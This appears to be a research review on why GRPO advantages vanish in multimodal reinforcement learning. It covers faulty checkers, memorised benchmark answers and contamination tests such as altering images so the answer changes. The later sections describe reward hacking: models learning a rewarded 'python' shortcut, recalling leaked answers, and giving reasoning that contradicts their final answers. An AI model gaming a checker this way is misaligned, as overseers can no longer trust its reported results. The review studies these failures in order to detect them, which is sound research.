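*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) calls a question a "verified hard problem" only if it is solvable and correct, no rollout succeeds, and every rollout finishes normally instead of hitting the length limit. These conditions rule out flawed questions and truncated answers as causes of the zero, but not a checker that rejects right answers.

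### Where the division comes from

The division into memorised answers, rewarded flawed reasoning and low-quality questions combines separate lines of research. None of the papers discussed here presents all three as causes of vanishing advantages.

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, come closest. They describe two bottlenecks in training vision-language models. The first, reachability, is the chance that a group contains at least one correct response, which is close to zero for hard questions. The second, identifiability, is whether the checker has enough information to tell a correct response from an incorrect one. They write the failure of identifiability as

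*H*(*C* | *T*) > 0

where *C* is whether the response is truly correct, reasoning included, *T* is the information available to the checker, and *H* measures the uncertainty about *C* that remains once *T* is known. If any uncertainty remains, even the best possible checker will sometimes be wrong. This covers flawed reasoning and hard questions, but has no separate place for memorised answers or wrong reference answers.

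Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, group memorised patterns with fabricated reasoning because a checker that tests only outcomes can't distinguish either from sound deduction. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links reinforcement learning to the recall of leaked answers in text-only models. Research on defective questions covers wrong labels and faulty tests.

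### True and observed success

A simple formula shows how far a pass rate can drift from real ability. Suppose a rollout reasons soundly with probability *s*, and sound reasoning always passes. An unsound rollout still reaches the reference answer with probability *f*. The observed pass rate is then

*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*

In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang and colleagues use the same formula to separate reasoning from guessing.

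With *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.9, half the rollouts reason soundly and pass, and 90% of the other half also pass, so *p* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If only sound reasoning passed, the question would be of ideal difficulty, and only about 0.4% of groups of eight (0.5⁸) would be all-pass. With the false positives, about 66% of groups (0.95⁸) are all-pass and give no signal.

The marks also provide very little information about the reasoning. A pass raises the probability that a rollout was sound only from 50% to 53% (0.5/0.95), and fewer than 1% of the all-pass groups consist entirely of sound rollouts. The pass rate can't determine both *s* and *f*, because different pairs of values can give the same rate. For example, the rate is 0.95 both for a model that reasons soundly 95% of the time and never passes by luck, and for a model that never reasons soundly but reaches the answer 95% of the time.

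Blind guessing seldom makes *f* as high as 0.9. Wang and colleagues put *f* under blind guessing at 1/*k* for a multiple-choice question with *k* options, and at about 0.05 when the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10. A higher *f* requires a reliable shortcut, such as a recalled answer or wording that gives the answer away without the image. To detect such wording, *ProSR* (2026) blanks the image and measures how often the model is still correct.

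Checkers also reject sound work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checker errors and give a general formula that allows for both kinds. If the checker rejects a sound rollout with probability *m*, the pass rate becomes

*p* = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

If a model solves a question nine times out of ten but the checker rejects 95% of its correct answers because of their notation, its pass rate is only 0.045, assuming no unsound rollout passes. Every rollout then fails in about 69% of its groups of eight, so the question looks very hard.

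The formula applies to one question at a time. Using averages over a whole dataset would underestimate the number of unanimous groups, because errors cluster on particular questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight rollouts, although differences in question difficulty may explain part of it.

### Lost signals and misleading signals

If an error in the marks gives every rollout in the group the same mark, the question contributes no signal. If the marks still differ, the error can reinforce the wrong rollouts.

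Suppose the dataset wrongly records the answer to the triangle question as 50. If all eight rollouts give the correct answer, 40, they are all marked wrong, every advantage is zero, and the only harm is wasted computation. But if one rollout adds 65 and 75 to get 130 and answers 50, it receives an advantage of +2.65 while each of the seven correct rollouts receives −0.38, so training makes the addition mistake more likely.

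*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) calls a wrong reference answer inactive if the model never produces it and active if the model sometimes does. The boundary is gradual. If the model gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no match and do no harm. The other 8% reinforce the mistake, which makes later matches more likely.

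Problems that provide no learning signal still reduce the gains from training. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter text model on 800 mathematics problems, replacing some of the reference answers with strings the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8 before training. After training, it was 44.5 with 10% of the answers replaced, 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. The total number of problems stayed the same, so the drop probably reflects both fewer usable problems and smaller effective batches.

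Whether a mixed group helps or misleads depends on the difference between the two pass probabilities. Gupta and Joshi call this difference *J*:

*J* = (1 − *m*) − *f*

*J* is the chance that a sound rollout passes minus the chance that an unsound one does. In the example with *f* = 0.9, *J* is 0.1, so the average reward gap between sound and unsound rollouts is a tenth of what a perfect checker would give, and training favours sound reasoning only weakly. With a wrong reference answer, sound rollouts never pass, so *m* is 1 and *J* is −*f*. Training then favours the wrong answer whenever the model can produce it.

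*J* is an average over all unsound rollouts, so it can hide one shortcut that always works. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Once every rollout contains that word, every group is all-pass and the advantages are zero, so training on the same reward can no longer correct the habit it created.

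The best measurement of how often each harm occurs comes from software, not images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, studied tasks in which a model repairs a program and hidden tests act as the checker. They looked for tests that reject correct repairs, and counted an error only after running a reasonable alternative repair and seeing it fail. They then traced the faulty tasks through three GRPO runs on 512 tasks:

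| Tasks with tests that reject correct repairs | Share of all groups or tasks | Share of groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved by the starting model | 11.1% of groups | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved by the starting model | 16.6% of tasks | 19.5% |

The never-solved tasks mostly wasted rollouts, while the sometimes-solved ones supplied almost a fifth of the groups that changed the model. One task asked for a warning that a feature was being withdrawn but didn't specify the wording, and its hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. In one group, every rollout added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four others failed only because of their wording. The model may have seen the sentence in earlier training, in which case the defective test was rewarding memorisation.

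These percentages depend on how programmers write bug reports and tests, so they don't apply to questions about images. The mechanism still applies, because GRPO treats the scores the same way in both cases.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Hints make sense when a question is too hard for the model, but they do harm when the reference answer is wrong. *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO* (2025) attributes all-fail groups to the model's limited reasoning ability and adds hints. In the triangle question, where the answer is wrongly recorded as 50, eight rollouts that all give the correct answer of 40 do no damage. If a hint steers some of them to 50, the group becomes mixed and training reinforces the error. The mixed group also raises the share of groups with a signal, so the run looks healthier.

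Paraphrasing a memorised question causes a different problem. *DIVA-GRPO* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases and image noise for easy questions and hints for hard ones, always keeping the recorded answer. If the model still recognises the reworded question, it recalls the same answer and passes again, so the extra rollouts are wasted. If it recognises only some versions, the pooled group contains both passes and failures, and training may reinforce the rollouts that relied on recall.

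A task can also look too hard because its description leaves something out. When Zhang and colleagues added one missing requirement to a task that the model had failed in all eight attempts, it succeeded in seven out of eight. Training on easier versions would have addressed a weakness the model didn't have. Similarly, hints can't help a model whose correct answers the checker rejects. *TinyV* (2025) reports that one rule-based mathematics checker rejected about 226,000 responses, of which 38.5% were correct.

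The opposite mistake is to discard every all-fail question as defective. This removes sound questions that the model might soon learn to solve, and *MagicBeanStalk* argues that such questions are useful because they show which skills the model lacks. Retiring every all-pass question as mastered does less harm, but it leaves memorised answers and flawed reasoning in the model and counts both as successes.

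### Is difficulty enough?

Many researchers would use question difficulty alone, without diagnosing why the advantage vanished. Gao and colleagues attribute vanishing advantages to questions that are too easy or too hard for the current model. *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) uses difficulty to choose data, adjust advantages and write prompts. Leng and colleagues select questions whose outcomes vary, regardless of why they vary.

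There is a good case for choosing questions by pass rate alone, without finding out why the advantage is zero. The pass rate is enough to predict how often a question will give a signal, and training already produces it, whereas finding the cause takes extra models, new variants of the question or human checks. If no rollout ever matches a wrong reference answer, avoiding the question works as well as correcting it, except that the data is lost.

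But the pass rate can't show what the model learns from a mixed group. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the never-solved tasks in their original set with tasks that the model sometimes solved. They compared this new set with an audited set, matched to the original in size and difficulty, in which they had removed or repaired faulty tasks.

| Training set | Groups with a signal | Average gain over the starting model |
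|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 61.6% | +1.4 points |
| Original set with never-solved tasks replaced | 70.8% | +0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 65.9% | +3.9 points |

Selecting by pass rate gave the most groups with a signal but the smallest gain. It couldn't remove faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, and these still supplied about a fifth of those groups. The gains are averages over two benchmarks and three runs, and the runs vary by one to three points, so the difference between the first two rows means little. The audited set's lead is more convincing, though it may come partly from replacing impossible tasks with hard ones that the model could learn to solve.

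The strongest evidence for images comes from Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry questions with every image replaced by a grey canvas, then tested it with the real images. Accuracy rose by 12.5 points, about half the 23.8 points gained by training with the real images. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey canvases produced 78% of the gain from training with the real images. The questions produced useful differences in reward even without the images, so much of the benchmark gain didn't come from learning to read diagrams.

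Ye and colleagues then built a set of coordinate plots whose questions the model almost never answered correctly without the image. Training on these raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding a described point among twenty from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on the ordinary geometry questions had barely changed accuracy on the same kind of task, which went from 47% to 46%. The new training plots closely resembled the test, so their large gain is unsurprising. The geometry result is harder to explain by difficulty alone, because the model had plenty to learn from those questions, but little of it involved finding things in an image.

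## What if the model has memorised the answer?

A model can pass every rollout by recalling a memorised answer or by solving the question each time, and the rewards are the same in both cases. Changing the question can reveal which it is doing. The most informative change makes the old answer wrong, because a model that relies on recall tends to repeat it. Most of the evidence comes from benchmark scores and text-only training. For multimodal training runs, the link between leaked answers and zero advantages is plausible but almost untested.

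### How questions and answers leak

Developers pretrain vision-language models on text and images from the web, which includes public question sets, often with their answers. These sets also borrow from one another. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 2,185 of the 2,941 questions they first collected for *MMReason* from existing benchmarks. One of their sources, MMStar, is a selection from earlier benchmarks, so a developer who removes one benchmark from the training data can leave copies of its questions in another. A model may also know an answer without having seen the benchmark, if it was trained on the benchmark's source material. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) note in *Mirage* that VQA-RAD, a radiology question set, comes directly from MedPix, a free online database of medical images and cases.

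Supervised fine-tuning leads to memorisation more directly than reinforcement learning, because it trains the model to reproduce the recorded answer. Reinforcement learning never shows the model that answer, but it rewards every match. Fifteen passes through a dataset with eight rollouts per question give the model 120 scored attempts at each question. The model can therefore memorise an answer during the reinforcement learning run itself, provided it sometimes gets the question right to begin with.

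Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, measure exposure as the number of copies of a question in the training data multiplied by the number of passes. They assume that more exposure makes memorisation more likely, but exposure doesn't guarantee it. In one experiment, they mixed RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, into about 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, for one pass. This single exposure gave no measurable advantage, as the model scored 51.8% on the leaked questions, against 52.1% for the model trained without them.

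### Why recall ends in an all-pass group

Suppose half the rollouts for the earlier triangle, with angles of 65° and 75°, recall the answer 40 and always pass, while the other half read the diagram and get it right 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.8. Rollouts that recall the answer score 0.2 above this, and those that read the diagram score 0.2 below it on average, so GRPO makes recall more likely, even though the model could already read the diagram correctly more often than not.

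The process reinforces itself until the model answers from memory in nearly every rollout. In almost every group, all the rollouts then pass, so their advantages are zero and don't train the model to use the diagram again.

### Removing the image

The simplest test is to ask the question without its picture. If the question needs the picture and the model still answers correctly, it may have memorised the answer.

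Park and colleagues checked this test on models they had contaminated on purpose. They trained two older open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the benchmark questions for one, two or three passes, so they knew which models had seen the answers. Without images, the untouched LLaVA scored 19.4% on MMStar. Five of its six contaminated versions scored higher, though one by only 0.4 points, or two questions. The sixth scored 8.7% without images but 50.7% with them, 13 points above the untouched model's score with images.

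In that sixth model, the image probably cued the memorised answers, so the model could not recall them without it. Refusals and malformed answers may also have lowered the score, since 8.7% is well below the 25% expected from random choice among four options. A low score on the no-image test therefore does not rule out memorisation.

Success without the image is just as hard to interpret. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six benchmarks with the images removed, without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Some of that is chance, because VQA-RAD's questions have yes-or-no answers and guessing gets half of them right. But GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions (48%) without the images, compared with 76% with them. Choosing randomly among the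 four options would get 25%.

Another of their experiments shows that this can happen without leakage. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, released a year before the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, on that benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and options were written. It can't have memorised the answers, because it had never seen the held-out questions.

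The wording of the prompt also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they compared. Testers who tell the model that the image is missing will therefore find fewer questions that it can answer without it.

### Removing the answer options

Yao and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from MathVista. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 40.8%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's fell from 58.2% to 37.8%. They attribute the drop to guessing and memorisation, but options also help a model that reasons properly. It can round a rough estimate to the nearest option, or notice a mistake because its result isn't on the list. The size of the drop doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

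They also give an example that looks more like recall, in which a model named the correct option letter without having received the options. Nothing in the question determines the letter, but a model that habitually ends its answers with one would be right a quarter of the time on four-option questions, so a single case is weak evidence. A success rate far above 25% over many questions would be good evidence. The test also can't detect a model that has memorised the value 40 rather than the letter C, because that model answers correctly with or without the options.

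### Cutting the question short

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from older text-only models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of a mathematics problem and let them continue. The table shows how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
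| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems. Mathematical skill doesn't let a model work out the exact wording of a sentence it hasn't seen, so a high completion rate is close to proof that the text was in the training data. The two AIME rows are a useful comparison because they come from the same competition a year apart, though each has only 30 problems. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3 models.

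Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have exposed the recall, because many of the recalled answers came with coherent solutions, and some with Python code that was never run.

A low completion rate is much less informative, because a model can remember an answer without remembering the question's wording. Park and colleagues found that tests of verbatim recall performed poorly on their contaminated vision-language models. Many diagram questions also consist of a few stock words, such as "find x", so the model has no distinctive wording to complete.

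### Changing the image so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues propose a test that makes the memorised answer wrong. For a photograph of a road sign with a limit of 35, the procedure works like this:

1. It picks a different option at random as the new correct answer, say 45.
2. A language model writes a detailed description of how the image must look for that answer to be right.
3. An image generator redraws the scene from this description and the outlines of the original, so the layout stays roughly the same.
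4. People discard the results in which the question no longer has one clear answer.

A model that reads the sign should answer 45, while one that has memorised the picture and its answer will tend to answer 35. The table shows LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy on MMStar under this test and the no-image test. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

| Training on the benchmark | Original | Altered image, new answer | No image |
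|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 69.3% | 19.4% |
| LoRA, one pass | 52.5% | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| LoRA, three passes | 54.3% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| Standard, one pass | 41.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Standard, three passes | 50.7% | 37.0% | 8.7% |

All twelve contaminated models, six of each type, did worse on the altered images than on the originals, while both untouched models did better. The untouched Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.0% on the originals and 78.2% on the altered images. After three passes of standard fine-tuning, it scored 99.0% on the originals but only 56.0% on the altered images.

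The untouched LLaVA gains 31 points because the altered images are much easier, often with the relevant object larger and clearer. A drop in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of contamination, but a mildly contaminated model could gain from the easier images and escape detection. The model with RealWorldQA in its larger training mixture was only narrowly detected, as its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, or eight questions out of 440.

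Another of their experiments avoids the difference in difficulty. NaturalBench contains pairs of real photographs for which the same question has different answers. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA scored about 66% on both halves. After three passes of standard fine-tuning on one half, it scored 98.6% on that half and 53.1% on the other. This drop is what we would expect if the model were recalling the answer it had learned for the other photograph in the pair.

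Damage from the fine-tuning could also explain part of such a drop, and counting the wrong answers that match the original answer would help to distinguish damage from memorisation. For example, relabelling the 75° angle in the triangle question as 85° changes the answer from 40 to 30. If all eight rollouts still give 40, that suggests recall, whereas eight different wrong answers suggest that the model can't do the problem. The test works only if the image determines the answer, and it can miss recall if the new image looks too different from the original. Park and colleagues found differences that large in 8 of 440 altered RealWorldQA images and 17 of 495 from MMStar.

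### How training can strengthen recall

Text-only experiments show that reinforcement learning can raise scores even when the rewards contain no information. Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which each rollout of Qwen2.5-Math-7B received a random reward of 1 or 0. The advantages hardly ever vanish under these rewards, but they are unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably, whereas Llama-3.1-8B gained little or got worse.

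Their explanation starts from clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can fall to 0.4 or rise to 0.6 before clipping acts. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever applies. Random updates therefore make likely tokens likelier on balance. If those tokens spell out a memorised answer, the model recalls it more reliably.

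Real mathematical ability could also have explained the gains. To check, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps, which no model could have seen. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards but made no reliable gain with random rewards, and its performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

This fits the leakage explanation, though the comparison is imperfect. Long arithmetic is a different skill from competition mathematics, and the arithmetic runs used a reward that gave partial credit for near misses instead of marking answers only right or wrong. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the answer format. The untrained model did much better without the chat template, the fixed text placed around each question.

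*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) traces the effect inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with random or incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the recorded answers became more predictable to the model, while the full text of question and answer became less predictable. The researchers then took questions that had gone from wrong to right during training and restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on these questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. On LiveMathBench, which the model hadn't seen, accuracy stayed at 70%.

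A weakness is that the researchers counted questions as leaked because they went from wrong to right, without checking each one separately. The untrained model scores 78% on the same MATH-500 questions in the layer experiment, so it must have been close to answering many of them correctly, and chance in sampling probably accounts for part of the change.

They also built a detector that reads the model's internal activity and suppresses 50 neurons when that activity suggests recall. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. It flagged none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. A tool like this could flag individual training questions, but it needs access to the model's internals, and the evidence for it covers only text.

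### Which remedies block the recalled answer?

The remedies differ mainly in whether a model that recalls the old answer can still pass.

| Remedy | Can the recalled answer still pass? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the question | the question is gone | loses a sound question and leaves the memory in place |
| Remove the options | yes, if the model recalls the value and not just the letter | applies only to multiple-choice questions |
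| Paraphrase the question or add image noise | yes | may only make the question harder to read |
| Change the image or numbers so that the answer changes | no | needs a reliable new answer |
| Keep only questions that need the image | yes, if the image triggers the recall | discards many questions |
| Add further steps to the question | yes, as the first step | makes the question harder without testing for recall |

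Dropping a memorised question is cheap and saves the rollouts. It is probably the right choice when there are plenty of fresh questions.

Paraphrasing the questions may not help, because the image and the answer stay the same, and the model may have memorised those. A language model can paraphrase in bulk, and Share-GRPO already pools rewards over rewritten questions. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on paraphrased MMStar questions that shared as little wording as possible with the originals. After three passes of standard fine-tuning, it scored 62.4% on the original wording, against 37.8% without that training. For paraphrasing to work as a remedy, a model trained on the original questions would have to fail on the paraphrases. The experiment tested the opposite direction, but if memory carries over in one direction, it probably does in the other.

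Image noise, which DIVA-GRPO adds to easy questions, also leaves the correct answer unchanged. But noise hides information, so a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model had been recalling a memorised answer. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 models and systems on blurred, distorted and recoloured images containing text. Under the worst distortion, the models and systems kept on average 83% of their accuracy on documents and similar images, but only 68% on charts, diagrams and tables.

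Changing the answer is the only alteration in the table that makes recall fail. For a diagram drawn by software, it is easy to change a number, redraw the figure and recompute the result. Photographs are harder to alter. Only 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and about a third of MMStar's 1,500 passed the manual check. When Park and colleagues used a reasoning model as the filter for RealWorldQA, it kept 294 questions, including 41 that people had not kept. Some of those 41 may be defective, which would add a new cause of zero advantages to the training data.

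Changing the answer doesn't guarantee a training signal either, because if every rollout repeats the old answer, the all-pass group becomes an all-fail group. But the contaminated models in Park and colleagues' main MMStar test got 33% to 71% of the altered questions right, so many of their groups might well be mixed.

### Selecting questions that need the image

If a model can answer a question without the image, training on that question gives it little incentive to use the image. Several filters remove such questions, whether the answer leaked into the model's training data or the question's text gives it away.

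Yao and colleagues gave the text of their open-ended questions to several strong models over several rounds and deleted any question that any model answered correctly. This reduced 2,941 questions to 1,384. Asadi and colleagues applied a similar rule to MMMU-Pro with three models, which left 428 of 1,730 questions.

The rule is too strict for multiple choice. Three models that guess independently among four options all miss a question only 42% of the time (0.75³), so lucky guesses would cause the rule to remove more than half of the questions that need the image. Asking each question several times and removing only those with a high success rate would keep more of the questions that need the image.

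*Truth in the Few* (2025) describes a filter for training data that compares the model's output with and without the image to find questions where the image matters. This is a sensible way to avoid questions that the model can answer from the text alone. But if the image triggers recall of a memorised answer, as it may have done in the contaminated LLaVA that scored 8.7% without images, removing the image changes the output a great deal, and the filter would keep memorised questions that it should reject.

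Benchmark scores may not show whether such selection helps. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K with the correct images, with blank images, and with images from other questions. The average over four benchmarks rose from 50.9 to 53.5 with the correct images, 53.2 with blank images and 54.2 with the wrong images. The wrong images' lead could be noise.

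The wording of a question strongly affects how much the image matters. On MathVerse questions whose text repeats most of the diagram's content, replacing the images with blank ones lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 54.8% to 50.5%. On questions that leave more to the diagram, accuracy fell from 45.9% to 20.1%. Selecting the second kind makes sense, but the questions used to measure success should need the image too.

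### Making the questions harder

*EvolvedGRPO* (Shen, Yu and colleagues) keeps changing the training questions as the model improves. A second model, the question generator, proposes edits, the answering model trains on the edited questions, and the two models take turns training. The generator's reward rises as the answering model's accuracy falls, provided the edited image stays faithful to the original and the new answer seems reliable. The reward stops rising once accuracy has fallen to about one success per group of attempts, to avoid groups in which every attempt fails. Questions receive more edits in later rounds.

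Image edits, such as a wave filter, leave the answer unchanged. Text edits add calculations to the end of the question. In one example, the original answer, *A*, is 6. The edit adds two steps, *Z* = |*A* − 5| and then *D* = 3*Z*/4 + 9/4, so the new answer is 3.

The table averages the results for a 7-billion-parameter model over three image benchmarks (MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse) and two text benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500).

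| Training | Image benchmarks | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.5 |
| GRPO | 50.1 | 75.0 |
| EvolvedGRPO | 52.2 | 79.2 |
| EvolvedGRPO without image edits | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| EvolvedGRPO without text edits | 51.6 | 75.0 |

EvolvedGRPO scores 2.1 points higher than GRPO on the image benchmarks and 4.2 points higher on the text benchmarks, and takes about 10% more computing time. The text gain depends entirely on the text edits, which suggests that the model mostly got better at long calculations. The model also kept improving for longer. On a separate validation set, plain GRPO rose from 57.6 to 59.4 in the first round and then only to 60.1 by the third, while EvolvedGRPO reached 62.1.

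The model can still rely on a memorised answer after these edits. If it remembers 6, it can do the added arithmetic and answer 3. The edits bring back differences in reward because the model sometimes gets the extra steps wrong, and they would work equally well on a question it could solve without having memorised the answer. The reference answers for the edited questions also come from a majority vote of the answering model's own outputs, so a consistent mistake becomes the reference answer.

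### Evidence from multimodal training runs

Of the researchers discussed here, only Shen and colleagues directly blame memorisation for vanishing advantages in multimodal training. They write that the model gradually memorises the images and text of its training set and recalls answers without real perception, so rewards vary little within a group. This explanation is reasonable, but they don't test it with altered answers or count how many all-pass groups come from recall. In their plot, the average reward under plain GRPO levels off at around 0.7 or below, so the model was still failing a good share of its questions when progress slowed. The plot can't show how many of its correct answers were memorised.

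The remaining studies each cover only part of the chain from memorised answers to vanishing advantages. Park and colleagues show that vision-language models can memorise image questions, but they used supervised fine-tuning and measured accuracy, not advantages. Wu and colleagues and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* show that reinforcement learning can draw out memorised answers, but only in text-only models from one family. Liu and colleagues found that all-pass groups persist from one pass to the next in text-only tool use, but recall and mastery would explain this equally well.

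A fairly small experiment could close the gap. Researchers could fine-tune a vision-language model on half of a question set, run GRPO on both halves, and compare the share of all-pass groups at matched difficulty. Changing the correct answers to the questions in those groups would then show how many groups depended on recall. Park and colleagues have released their code and altered images, which would supply much of the material.

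## What if flawed reasoning reaches the right answer?

A checker that scores only the final answer rewards flawed reasoning whenever the answer is right. Some of these right answers are luck, but training can also make such reasoning more common. In one multimodal run, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, while correct answers that the model's reasoning didn't support rose by 4.5 points. Scoring the reasoning too can restore a training signal when every answer in a group is correct, as long as the model doesn't learn to fool the scorer.

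### What flawed reasoning looks like

Invented visual evidence is the hardest form of flawed reasoning to notice, because the text reads well and readers can only catch the error by checking the image. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with GRPO and sorted its mistakes on WeMath, a set of diagram-based mathematics problems. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but perception errors, such as misread labels, hardly changed. This suggests that rewarding final answers did little to correct the misreadings. Because they counted failures, the result doesn't show how often a misreading still leads to the right answer.

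A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong calculation. Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, describe a number-sequence puzzle in which each term joins consecutive odd numbers together, so the next term joins 21 and 23. Two models chose the right option by working with differences between the terms, although those differences followed no consistent pattern.

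In other cases the reasoning contradicts the answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a response that derives −11 but gives 10 as its final answer, which the checker accepts. On multiple-choice questions, the model typically works out one answer and then picks a different letter or the nearest option. On open questions, it tends to replace its result at the end with a number it never derived.

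### When luck becomes reward hacking

A rollout that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning is a false positive. The flawed reasoning becomes reward hacking when training makes it more common because it earns rewards. Deng and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any correct answer with clearly flawed reasoning, so they are counting false positives.

Flawed reasoning can spread even if training rewards it no more than sound reasoning. Suppose 50% of a model's rollouts on a question are sound, 20% reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and 30% are wrong. The checker gives the first two kinds the same reward, so training makes both more likely and wrong answers less likely. If training eliminates the wrong answers without changing the ratio of sound to flawed rollouts, 71% of rollouts end up sound and 29% flawed. Every rollout in every group then passes, so the reward does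 nothing to reduce the flawed share.

This requires a flawed method that works repeatedly. Reinforcing a random guess teaches the model at most the answer to one question, but a habit such as choosing the option nearest to the result of a failed calculation can earn rewards on many questions, including ones the model has never seen.

### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

Jia and colleagues tracked whether a model's reasoning agreed with its final answers throughout a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the *VL-Rethinker* questions with eight rollouts per question, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A judge model extracted the conclusion of the reasoning and compared it with the final answer.

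Accuracy rose from 51% to 54% over the run. The share of responses whose reasoning and answer disagreed rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140, and the share that were correct but inconsistent rose from 2% to 6%. Subtracting this last share from accuracy gives what they call reliability-conditioned accuracy:

reliability-conditioned accuracy = accuracy − share correct but inconsistent

The untrained model scored 49.0 − 1.7 = 47.3%. The trained model scored 53.6 − 6.2 = 47.4%, so by this measure the whole run gained only 0.1 points. The score had peaked at 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell by nearly four points. That decline also fits a stricter definition of reward hacking that Wang and colleagues cite in their survey, in which optimising the measured reward lowers performance on the true objective.

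Training encouraged inconsistent responses even though most of them were wrong, probably because the alternative was rewarded even less often. When a model calculates a value that isn't among the options, it gets no reward for reporting that value, but it sometimes gets one for switching to a listed option. After training, about 34% of the inconsistent multiple-choice responses were correct, somewhat better than a random choice among four options.

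Removing the options wouldn't have prevented the problem, though. Inconsistency rose from 5.9% to 20.4% on multiple-choice questions and from 1.8% to 14.7% on open ones. Using a larger model didn't prevent it either. The 7B model started with fewer correct-but-inconsistent answers than the 3B model, but the share rose in both.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a separate comparison, training on the same questions left inconsistency at 8.2%, less than half the level in the main run. The judge also had no access to the images, so it could mistake an answer letter for a contradiction when the options appeared only in the picture. It sometimes made the same mistake with a late correction. But it passed any response whose reasoning led to its answer, even if the model had made up visual details. The 6% therefore covers one kind of false positive and includes some misjudged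 responses.

The training data also made a difference. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, which has no images, inconsistency on the multimodal tests fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%. They also inspected 500 training rollouts at each checkpoint. On GSM8K, at most 0.2% were inconsistent yet scored above 0.5, compared with 2.4% to 5.6% on the multimodal questions. The multimodal run therefore rewarded many more contradictions, but the two sets differ in much more than images, so this doesn't show that images cause the problem.

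Human review gives some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge model. Deng and colleagues sampled 500 responses from each of four benchmarks and had ten experts review each response. They counted responses that a strict majority judged to have a correct answer but clear errors, contradictions or shortcuts in the reasoning. Their own model had fewer of these than two other reasoning models, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, by an average of 4.7 points on MathVista, 3.3 on ChartQA, 2.5 on ScienceQA and 3.0 on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning.

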